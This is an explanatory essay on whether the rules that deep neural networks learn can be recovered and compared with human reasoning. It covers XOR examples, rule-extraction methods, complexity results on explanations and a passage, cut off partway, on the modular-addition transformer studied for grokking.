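# Do deep neural networks reason the way humans do? The opacity of learned rules in multilayer networks

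## What a learned rule is, and what it would mean to recover or share one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Such programs recognise faces, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. A deep network has several layers between its input and output. Engineers choose the network's layout and training method, and training then sets a very large number of values that determine what the network does with any input. The procedure these values amount to, which nobody wrote, is the network's learned rule. Engineers can print out every value but often can't say what the rule is, a problem known as opacity.

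Opacity raises two questions. The first is whether people can recover a learned rule, meaning state it in a form they can follow and use to predict what the network will do, and if they can't, what stops them. The second is whether a similarity between networks and people, in structure or behaviour, justifies saying that they reason alike. Five cases bear mainly on recovery. They cover methods for rewriting a network as readable rules, one tiny and one very large network whose workings researchers have analysed, and neurons and whole systems whose concepts may not match human ones. Three more cases bear on similarity, and they cover a 1980s model of English verbs, vision, and tests of reasoning.

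### How a network comes by its rule

A network is made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes on a single number, its activation. In the simplest kind of neuron, the activation is 1 if the sum z is above zero and 0 otherwise, written step(z). The neurons are arranged in rows. The input row receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, the output row gives the answer, and any row in between is a hidden layer. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this basic idea has stayed the same since the field began. Networks have grown much larger, though, and a modern one can have trillions of weights.

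Training finds the weights. The best-known method is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) set out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*. The weights start as small random numbers. The program feeds in an example, computes the activations layer by layer, and compares the output with the answer the trainers want. It then works backwards through the layers and gives each neuron a share of the error, according to how strongly that neuron fed the ones after it. Every weight changes by

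Δw = η × δ × o

where o is the activation of the sending neuron, δ is the receiving neuron's share of the error, and η is a small constant that sets the pace. (The method needs activations that rise smoothly, so trained networks use a curve in place of the abrupt step.) Thousands or millions of repetitions bring the error down. Nothing in the procedure refers to a rule, and any set of weights that makes the error small enough will do.

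A learned rule can surprise the person who trained the network. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a Humvee by showing it camera images together with his own steering. It drove well until it approached a bridge and swerved. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts that Pomerleau found the cause only after testing the network on many different images. It had been following the grass at the roadside. This was a heuristic, a shortcut that works on some inputs but is not a general rule. Pomerleau recovered it from the network's behaviour alone, without reading its weights, but he knew to look for it only after the network had failed.

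### One function, two algorithms

A network's behaviour does not determine which rule it has learned, as an example small enough to work by hand shows. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and it should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

A single neuron cannot compute exclusive or (XOR). If the neuron has weights w1 and w2 and bias b, it must stay off when both inputs are 0, so b is at most 0. It must come on when either input alone is 1, so w1 + b and w2 + b both exceed 0. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and since b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b > 0 too. The neuron therefore comes on when both inputs are 1, where it should stay off. A network with a hidden layer can compute XOR in more than one way.

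Version A:
- h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
- output = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

Version B:
- h1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)
- output = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

| x1, x2 | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

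Version A counts how many inputs are on. Its h1 comes on if at least one input is on, its h2 comes on if both are, and the output is "at least one, but not both". Version B compares the two inputs. Its h1 comes on for "the first without the second", its h2 for "the second without the first", and the output is "either of these". When only one input is on, A's hidden activations don't show which one it is, while B's don't distinguish "both on" from "both off". The two networks reach the same answers by different steps, so they share a function but not an algorithm. A person who sees only the output column cannot tell which network produced it.

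Testing more inputs sometimes helps to tell the two networks apart. If both receive 0.5 on each input, a value neither was built for, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Behaviour is therefore evidence about the algorithm when it comes from inputs on which the candidate algorithms disagree, but it is hard to know in advance which inputs those are.

We can tell the two versions apart faster by ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see how its output changes. If we hold h2 at 0 in each version, A gives the wrong answer when both inputs are on, because it has lost its exception for "both". B gives the wrong answer when only the second input is on.

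Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on this problem hundreds of times. They had first drawn a solution by hand, with one hidden neuron that came on only when both inputs were on. In one trained network, after 558 passes through the four input patterns, the hidden neuron came on only when both inputs were off. The output neuron had a bias of 6.3, from which each active input subtracted 4.2 and the hidden neuron, when on, subtracted 9.4. The rule is hard to see from these weights at a glance, but a few additions recover it. If we treat each activation as fully on or off, the sums are −3.1 for no active inputs, 2.1 for one and −2.1 for two, so the output comes on only when exactly one input is on.

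In larger networks, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts that carries out one identifiable task. They usually test a proposed circuit with a large ablation, removing everything outside it and checking that the network still gives the same answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one circuit would pass this test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on exclusive-or and tried every possible circuit in it. Eighty-five reproduced the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations of a single network. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from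 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the count, but not to one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might behave differently. But the problem persisted in the one larger network they tested, which tells handwritten zeros from ones: its last few layers alone held 3,209 valid circuits. Each trained network still carries out one definite computation, which its weights fix completely, but many simplified accounts of that computation pass the test. Any of these accounts may satisfy someone who only wants to predict the output, a position the paper takes seriously. But the accounts describe different steps, so choosing any one of them won't establish whether the network takes the same steps as a person.

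### Which kind of opacity concerns the rule

The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its weights. Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. If a network's random starting weights happened to match exactly the weights another network had reached through training, both would follow the same rule and be equally hard to read, although the first would have no training history. A network with only two weights may be easy to read even if nobody can reconstruct which examples, in which order, produced those weights.

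Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, similarly distinguishes how-opacity from what-opacity. How-opacity concerns how training alters the network in response to data. What-opacity concerns what the network learned, and in particular which features of the data its success depends on. Particle physicists have addressed what-opacity on its own by removing information about a particle's mass from the data and measuring how much worse a network then identified the particle.

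Inference-opacity and what-opacity concern learned rules themselves, while training-opacity and how-opacity concern where the rules came from. A person could recover a rule without ever knowing where it came from. Inference-opacity and what-opacity overlap but are not quite the same, since someone might follow every step of a calculation without knowing what one of its intermediate quantities represents.

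Søgaard also asks what makes a network inference-opaque. He takes a model that people find easy to read, such as a small decision tree (a chain of if-then questions), adds one property of neural networks, and asks whether the model becomes unreadable. It stays readable with continuous numbers, non-linear functions or hidden quantities, but not when it becomes very large, since people can't follow a tree with a million branches either. Søgaard has no proof that size is the only cause, and the test relies on intuitions about what counts as readable. It also seems weakest for small models that contain a quantity people have no word for.

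### Four meanings of "impossible to recover"

People who call a learned rule impossible to recover may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the work is too much for people. Nobody can hold a billion weights in mind, and pruning does not help enough. Søgaard notes that a network of a million weights still has 50,000 after engineers remove 95% of them. This limit comes from human time and memory, and better tools can reduce it.

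They may mean that the computation is provably too much for any machine in the worst case. Checking a proposed rule against a network by brute force takes 2ⁿ trials for n on-off inputs, which is 4 for the network above and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred inputs. Faster methods exist, but theorists have proved that some forms of explanation are computationally hard whatever the method. These proofs apply to the hardest networks of a given type, so a particular network may be easier to explain.

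A third possibility is that no short rule exists. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions from ten on-off inputs to one on-off output, and a plain table of answers for any of them takes 1,024 bits. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million has a description even 25 bits shorter than its table. Nearly all of these functions therefore can't be stated much more briefly than by listing every case. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that modern networks may also have no succinct description that humans could comprehend. This counting argument does not establish that conjecture, because networks that learn from photographs or text are not random draws from all possible functions, and the regularities in their data give some reason to expect shorter rules.

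Finally, a rule may exist and even be short, but use concepts that people lack. In the Scientific American article, the roboticist Hod Lipson compares this to meeting an alien whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour. The computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi gives a more practical example there: a network trained on old mammograms might pick up a sign of future cancer that no doctor has noticed. People might be able to acquire such a concept, unlike a short rule that doesn't exist.

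### "Networks reason as we do", at three levels

Nguyen reports that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the training method described above, believes today's language models understand language the same way humans do. Nguyen adds that Hinton does not appear to define understanding. Whether Hinton is right depends largely on what "the same way" means, and the standard framework for clarifying this is the neuroscientist David Marr's. In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that a complete understanding of any information-processing device needs three levels of explanation: what it computes and why, what representation and steps it uses, and what physical material it runs on.

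His example is a cash register, which computes addition because the rules of shopping require it. Buying nothing costs nothing, returning an item cancels its price, and the bill stays the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles. Those conditions define addition. The register might use the schoolbook steps, adding the rightmost digits first and carrying, and its material might be gears or transistors. A child who adds on paper may use the same steps in a different material.

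At the level of what is computed, "networks reason as we do" means that networks and people solve the same problem. High scores on tests that humans also take are weaker evidence for this than they appear. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the problem a language model is trained to solve is predicting the next piece of text. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. A person who counts would not find 29 so much harder. Stronger models have since appeared, but the example shows that a model can answer one set of questions well while solving a different problem from the one people solve.

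At the level of steps, the claim is that networks and people use the same algorithm. Most people seem to mean this by reasoning alike, and versions A and B put it in doubt whenever the only evidence is matching answers. Errors are better evidence of which algorithm is in use. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for the same computation, judging depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes, and experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain did not use the first. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing error patterns, reaction times and what people can put into words, as well as accuracy. They also argue that networks now combine ideas and produce novelty in ways that once counted as evidence that the human mind manipulates symbols, and that this evidence is therefore much weaker. The argument seems sound, but by the same reasoning such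 behaviour cannot by itself show that people compute as networks do.

At the level of material, the claim is that networks and brains have similar machinery. Similar machinery is not necessary for similar steps, since the child and the cash register may share an algorithm despite being made of different materials. It is not sufficient either, since A and B have identical neurons in an identical layout but use different algorithms. Marr urged extreme caution about inferring algorithms from findings on nerve cells.

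The levels are less distinct than this suggests. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, objects that "implementation" lumps together a system's internal causal structure, its functions as an organism and its coupling to an environment. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, since the same weights serve as both. Whether two networks count as the same also depends on how finely they are described. The exclusive-or network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams drew by hand has a neuron for "both on", and the one they trained has a neuron for "both off". The drawn network responds to any input, with one exception handled separately, while the trained one starts from "on" and subtracts. In a coarser description they are the same, since both combine the inputs with one detector for a special case.

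## Rewriting a trained network as if-then rules

The most direct way to recover a learned rule is to translate the network into statements of the form "if these conditions hold, give this answer", which a person can read and apply by hand. Researchers have worked on this approach, called rule extraction, since the late 1980s. Some methods translate the network one neuron at a time from its weights, while others ignore the weights and fit rules to the network's answers.

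### Reading rules off each neuron

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, started from networks that were easier to read than most. They built a network whose neurons and weights matched rules that biologists already had for a problem, then trained it on examples to correct those rules. To extract the corrected rules, they assumed that every neuron is almost fully on or almost fully off, so that it works as a yes-or-no condition. They also assumed that training leaves the meaning of each neuron roughly unchanged, so that an extracted rule can keep the name of the original one, whereas a network trained from random weights has no original rules to take names from.

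An obvious method is to search for every combination of inputs that is enough to turn a neuron on. Suppose neuron A receives B, C and D with a weight of 2 each and E with a weight of −2, and comes on when the sum exceeds 3. The search returns one rule that A is on if B, C and D are all on, and three rules that A is on if two of them are on and E is off, one for each pair. The number of combinations doubles with every added input, and the lists of rules get long. Towell and Shavlik tried a version of this search on networks that recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Even with a cap on how many rules it could find, the search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total.

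The four rules for A amount to a single one: A is on if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold. Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, looks for rules of this form directly:

1. Group the links into each neuron that have similar weights.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete any group that cannot affect whether the neuron comes on, or that made no difference on any training example.
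4. Retrain the biases alone, to repair the damage from the earlier steps.
5. Write each neuron as a rule with a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule to "M of N" where the arithmetic allows.

In one example, a neuron has seven incoming links, four with an average weight of 1.1 and three with an average of 6.1. One strong input plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, while two strong inputs alone give 12.2. The neuron's threshold lies between these totals, so the weak links never matter and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs". Other neurons need several rules. A neuron with a threshold of 10, four inputs with weights of 5.1 and three with weights of 3.5 activates when it receives any two of the stronger inputs, one stronger and two weaker inputs, or all three weaker inputs.

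On the training examples, the MofN rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for a second DNA problem, compared with 87% and 86% for the long lists from the exhaustive search. When the network was wrong, however, the MofN rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the other problem. These two figures rest on few cases because the network rarely made errors. But errors are better evidence than correct answers of which steps a system takes, and the rules mostly failed to reproduce the network's errors.

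### Using the network as an oracle

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik took the other approach in the mid-1990s with a program called TREPAN. It uses the network as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings don't matter, and fits a decision tree to those answers. It first runs the training examples through the network and records its answers, right or wrong. It then picks the test on the inputs that best separates the "yes" answers from the "no" answers. Each test can be an M-of-N condition, which keeps the tree small.

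TREPAN repeats this process within each branch. An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data here, because every test divides the examples further. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that meet all the conditions leading to the branch and runs the network on them too. It first extends the tree where that should most improve the match with the network, and stops when nearly all the inputs in each branch get the same output or the tree reaches a size limit.

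This method works on any system that produces outputs, including any network. However, it cannot distinguish two algorithms that compute the same function, such as versions A and B of the exclusive-or network. A neuron-by-neuron translation does distinguish them, so anyone who wants to know whether a network takes the same steps as a person needs rules for its hidden neurons.

### From layer to layer in deep networks

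Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether such rules exist for image networks with several hidden layers. For each neuron they chose an activation level above which it counts as on, and did the same for its inputs. They ranked the inputs by the size of their weights and tried every M-of-N rule on the top one, the top two, and so on. They kept the rule with the lowest score on

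L = E + β × C

where E is the share of test cases in which the rule and the neuron disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how much complexity counts. To measure complexity they wrote the M-of-N rule out as plain if-then rules, counted the conditions, and put the count on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1.

For one neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was a "5 of 13", meaning that at least 5 of 13 conditions must hold. A mild penalty on complexity reduced it to a "3 of 4" with about 1.7 times as many errors. A heavy penalty reduced it to a single input, with about five times as many errors as the original rule.

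Layers of the same network can differ greatly in how well simple rules describe them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had two layers that process small patches of the image, then a layer of 128 neurons, then a final layer with one output per digit. The final layer was easy to describe. Rules that used as few as 3 of the 128 neurons often matched an output more than 99% of the time, and a small penalty on complexity cut it from 0.7 to 0.06 while accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. The 128-neuron layer was the hardest to describe. Many of its inputs had too little effect individually to be included in a rule but had a large effect together, and some error remained however complex the rule was.

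The pattern also depended on the network's design and training. With a different activation function, the rules for the first three layers were much simpler and about as accurate. When the researchers first trained those layers to reproduce their input images, the hidden neurons became easier to describe, but no rule, however complex, was accurate for the final layer.

These figures make the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers fed each layer's rules with the network's real activations. In a complete translation, each layer's rules would take their input from the previous layer's rules, and the errors would build up. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tentatively conclude that extracting rules from hidden layers is impractical and may be infeasible. Their search did not cover every possible rule, so better ones may exist.

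The researchers also altered 1,000 digit images slightly to fool a network, which then misclassified all of them. When they replaced the network's output layer with extracted rules, 376 of the images were classified correctly. They see this as a possible defence against such attacks. But the result is discouraging for recovering the network's own rules, since the extracted rules had matched the network on almost all ordinary images yet disagreed with it on more than a third of the altered ones.

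### How the language of the rules affects their length

Part of the difficulty is the form the rules have to take. A neuron that turns on when at least 3 of its 5 inputs are on needs 10 separate if-then rules, one for each set of three inputs. No shorter list works, because a single rule covering two of these sets could require only the inputs they share. They share at most two, so the rule would also turn the neuron on when only those inputs were on. The same argument applies to any neuron that needs at least M of its N inputs on, and the number of rules grows very fast.

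| The neuron comes on when | Separate if-then rules | Tests in a decision diagram |
|---|---|---|
| at least 3 of 5 inputs are on | 10 | 9 |
| at least 11 of 21 are on | 352,716 | 121 |
| at least 26 of 51 are on | about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 676 |

A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin, so it only has to track how many inputs so far were on and how many were off. The English description, "at least 26 of 51", is even shorter. Someone allowed to count would call this neuron simple, while someone limited to if-then rules would call the same neuron hopelessly opaque. Opacity therefore depends partly on the language people allow themselves to use when writing the rules.

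All three neurons in the table score 1, the maximum, on Odense and d'Avila Garcez's complexity scale, although a majority vote is easy to understand. The scale therefore overstates how hard some rules are to read, which affects how to interpret the results on deep networks. This overstatement does not account for their main finding, because errors remained in the hidden layers even when complex rules carried no penalty.

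A richer rule language helps only if it suits the network. The word "majority" would be no use if the 51 inputs had unrelated weights. Odense (2019) argues in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* that networks and systems of logical rules differ mainly in complexity, not in the kind of computation. For most practical purposes, a rule system can match a network as closely as anyone likes, but it may be no easier to read. Even a short rule about 51 hidden neurons is of little use to someone who doesn't know what those neurons represent.

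### Which questions are provably hard

A person might ask only why the network gave one particular answer, rather than look for the whole rule. If the 26-of-51 neuron has 30 inputs on, the smallest change that would turn it off is switching off 5 of them. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the answer regardless of the other inputs. The smallest sufficient reasons here are any 26 of the 30 inputs that are on. Both are easy to find for this neuron. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for whole classes of models with on-off inputs.

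| Question about one input | Decision trees | Single neurons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Does this given set of inputs settle the answer? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Does any set of at most k inputs settle the answer? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

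"Easy" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes", but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most theorists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed "no" instead. Theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions are harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. #P-complete questions are the counting counterpart of NP-complete ones.

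The results for multilayer networks rely on the fact that neurons can compute logical operations. If a neuron's activation is its sum when positive and 0 otherwise, one neuron can compute "not x" as max(0, 1 − x), and another can compute "all n inputs are on" as max(0, sum − (n − 1)). Anyone can therefore turn a logic puzzle into a network, so a fast method for explaining every network would also solve every such puzzle. Barceló and colleagues also proved that, with limits on the size of the weights and under a further assumption from complexity theory, the minimum-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

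A problem can be hard for a computer without being hard for a person. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually find easy to follow. The counting problem for a single neuron is hard only when the neuron's weights are very large numbers. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a stand-in for readability.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's answer by itself. This problem is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one given input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs. Deciding whether removing at most u neurons would change the answer to a given input is also NP-complete. Restricting these problems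 to shallow networks does not make them easy, and neither does accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest.

Adolfi and colleagues did identify an easier problem, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which a computer can do quickly for a given input. Such a circuit gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, but it may include any number of useless ones. They suggest that popular methods, which delete one component at a time and keep the deletion if little changes, find circuits of this kind. That would explain why the circuits these methods produce often contain superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

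Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that replacing the network with many small, readable models that vote does not, in general, avoid these problems. For a group of voting decision trees, finding the minimum change is NP-complete and finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as for a neural network. The questions stay hard even if each model in the group has a small fixed size, and two linear models (each a weighted sum with a threshold) are enough to make them hard. If the group has only a few decision trees, however, a computer can answer several of the questions quickly. By this measure at least, anyone who extracts rules as a set of trees would do better with a few large trees than with many small ones.

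Explaining a model's behaviour in general can be easier than explaining one answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of inputs that, when fixed, preserve an answer with high probability instead of with certainty. Suppose a model with two on-off inputs outputs 0 only when the first is on and the second is off, and someone wants to explain its answer of 1 when both are on. If neither input is fixed, a random input gives the same answer with probability 3/4. If only the first is fixed as on, the probability drops to 1/2. Because fixing an extra input can make the explanation of a single answer worse, a program can't just discard inputs one at a time and trust the result.

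The problem disappears when the probability is averaged over all the cases a model might face. In the example, the average probability of getting the same answer rises from 0.625 with nothing fixed to 0.75 with the first input fixed. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that fixing more inputs never lowers this average. A computer can therefore quickly find a set of inputs from which none can be removed, even for a neural network, if it takes the average over a fixed set of data. The equivalent task for a single answer is NP-hard. The set found this way shows which inputs matter but not how the network combines them, so it falls well short of a recovered rule.

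### Whether trained networks are hard cases

All of these hardness proofs concern the worst case, and the hardest networks may be logic puzzles encoded as networks that training would never produce. Barceló and colleagues list this worst-case focus as a limitation of their work. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. But they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't behave like the network.

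That evidence seems weak, since the methods may fail because they are crude rather than because the networks are hard to rewrite as rules. Researchers have also fully recovered the rule that at least one small network learned for modular addition. The proofs rule out a method guaranteed to work on every network, but they don't establish how often a good method would work on the networks people use.

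Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that some guarantees are possible for particular trained networks. Researchers usually check a circuit by comparing it with the network on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, and give the pair to a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output. If the verifier succeeds, the circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by less than a certain amount. They can also prove that the circuit still works when the neurons outside it take any values that such a region of inputs could produce. On standard image networks, they found circuits with these guarantees, while tiny changes to the input broke circuits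 found by sampling.

They also show that "smallest circuit" can mean several things. One of their examples has six components, and its output is the exclusive-or of all six, which works out to be simply the second input, x2. The first component is x2, the second and third are both x1, the fourth and fifth are both "x1 or x2 but not both", and the sixth is always 0. Each of these circuits gives the right output on every input:

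- Components 1 to 5 form a quasi-minimal circuit, because removing component 1 breaks it.
- Components 1, 2 and 3 form a locally minimal circuit, because removing any one of them breaks it, though removing 2 and 3 together does not.
- Components 2 and 4 form a subset-minimal circuit, because no smaller part of it works.
- Component 1 alone is the smallest circuit of all.

The circuit made of components 2 and 4 computes x2 indirectly from x1, and component 1 just copies it. Proving that a circuit matches the network and has no spare parts therefore doesn't settle which steps to attribute to the network. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem by counting circuits. The stronger kinds of minimality also require more calls to the verifier, each of which can be slow. The guarantees cover regions around chosen inputs, so a circuit may still fail elsewhere.

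### The complexity gap

Rao (2025) proves a limit on explanations in any language in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function f. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation g with K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, must differ from f on at least one input. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f. That is impossible, because that program is shorter than the shortest program for f.

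The theorem is correct, but it is a much weaker argument against neural networks than it may appear. K(f) depends on the function a network computes, not on its number of weights. If a network with a million weights has learned "at least 26 of 51", a very short program can compute the same function, and Rao also proves that a simple function has an equally simple perfect explanation. To use the theorem against a particular network, someone would have to show that no short program computes its function, and no general procedure can calculate K.

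The theorem also allows a short explanation to be wrong on as few as one input. Suppose a network follows the rule "at least 26 of 51" except on one randomly chosen input, where it gives the opposite answer. Describing the exception takes about 51 extra bits. Most people would accept an explanation that leaves it out, since it would be wrong on only one of 2⁵¹ (about two quadrillion) possible inputs.

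Rao tries to show that the errors can be large. Rao claims that for nearly every random function of n on-off inputs, an explanation must be wrong on at least a quarter of the input combinations unless it is almost as long as the full table of 2ⁿ answers. This can't be right as stated, because a program that stores nine tenths of the table and answers 0 for the rest will be wrong on only about 5% of combinations. The calculation holds for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table's length, but trained networks are not random functions.

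Rao also concludes that explanations of smooth functions get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows. This holds for the most irregular smooth functions but not for many others. For example, the average of the inputs is a smooth function that can be stated in one line, however many inputs there are.

### The argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that the valuable abilities of large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, are exactly the ones that human-readable rules can't capture. Cheng argues that if someone could fully explain an LLM, a set of such rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs. That set would be equivalent to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down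 their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems have proved much weaker than LLMs, so readable rules can't cover everything an LLM does.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the step from readable rules to expert systems, the term has to cover every possible set of readable rules. The historical evidence covers only the sets that engineers wrote by asking experts. The failure of those systems shows that experts could not state the rules they followed, if they followed any. Such rules might still exist, and someone might be able to extract them from a network that had already learned the task.

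Cheng replies that if-then rules, however many there are, can't capture variables that depend on each other continuously, because the rules are discrete. In butchery, for example, the best angle for the wrist depends on the position of the blade, which depends on the force applied, which depends on the angle. This may be a fair criticism of if-then rules, but Cheng also applies it to mathematical formulas, where it fails because a finite string of symbols can describe a continuous relationship. For several weights joined by springs, a few lines of equations describe exactly how the motion of each weight depends continuously on all the others.

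The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. If no set of readable rules covers everything an LLM does, then the rules miss at least one of its abilities. It doesn't follow that they miss all of its valuable abilities, or that everything they miss is valuable, since some of it could be errors and quirks left over from training.

In Towell and Shavlik's experiments, the valuable part of what a small network had learned fit into readable rules that experts had not been able to write. The biologists' original rules for promoters recognised none of the 53 in the data. Training turned those rules into a much more accurate network, and the rules extracted from that network were about as accurate as the network on new examples. They were also more accurate than rules from the methods that learned or revised rules without a network. The network had about 3,000 links, so the result is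 only weak evidence about whether the same is possible for an LLM, but Cheng's argument gives no reason to think that it isn't.

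## A small network whose rule for modular addition was recovered

The best-known network whose learned rule people have recovered does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 11 + 3 = 14 and the count restarts after 12, which is called the modulus. With a modulus of p, the answer to a + b is the remainder after dividing the sum by p.

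### From memorising to generalising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to add modulo 113. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. The network first turns each number into a list of 128 learned values, its embedding. An attention layer then combines information about both numbers at the equals sign, weighting each by an amount that depends on the numbers. The result passes through a hidden layer of 512 neurons to the output layer, which scores each of the 113 possible answers. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

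There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorised answers don't help with unseen pairs, so by then the network must have had a general rule.

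### The rule in formulas

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the network's weights and activations. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/p, where 2π is a full turn and k is a whole number, the frequency.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these values through two identities from school trigonometry:
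   - cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   - sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer compares the result with every candidate answer c: cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up these values over several frequencies, so that score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every term in the sum is 1. The network needs no separate step to wrap around, because adding a full turn to an angle doesn't change its cosine.

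Suppose p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, with frequencies 1 and 2. The ordinary sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone would also give the right answer the highest score, but only by 1.00 to 0.62. With a modulus of 113, the gap would shrink to 1.000 against 0.998, and a little noise could reverse the order. Adding frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gave each its own weight in the sum.

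### Evidence that the network follows this rule

The researchers first applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of only five of those.

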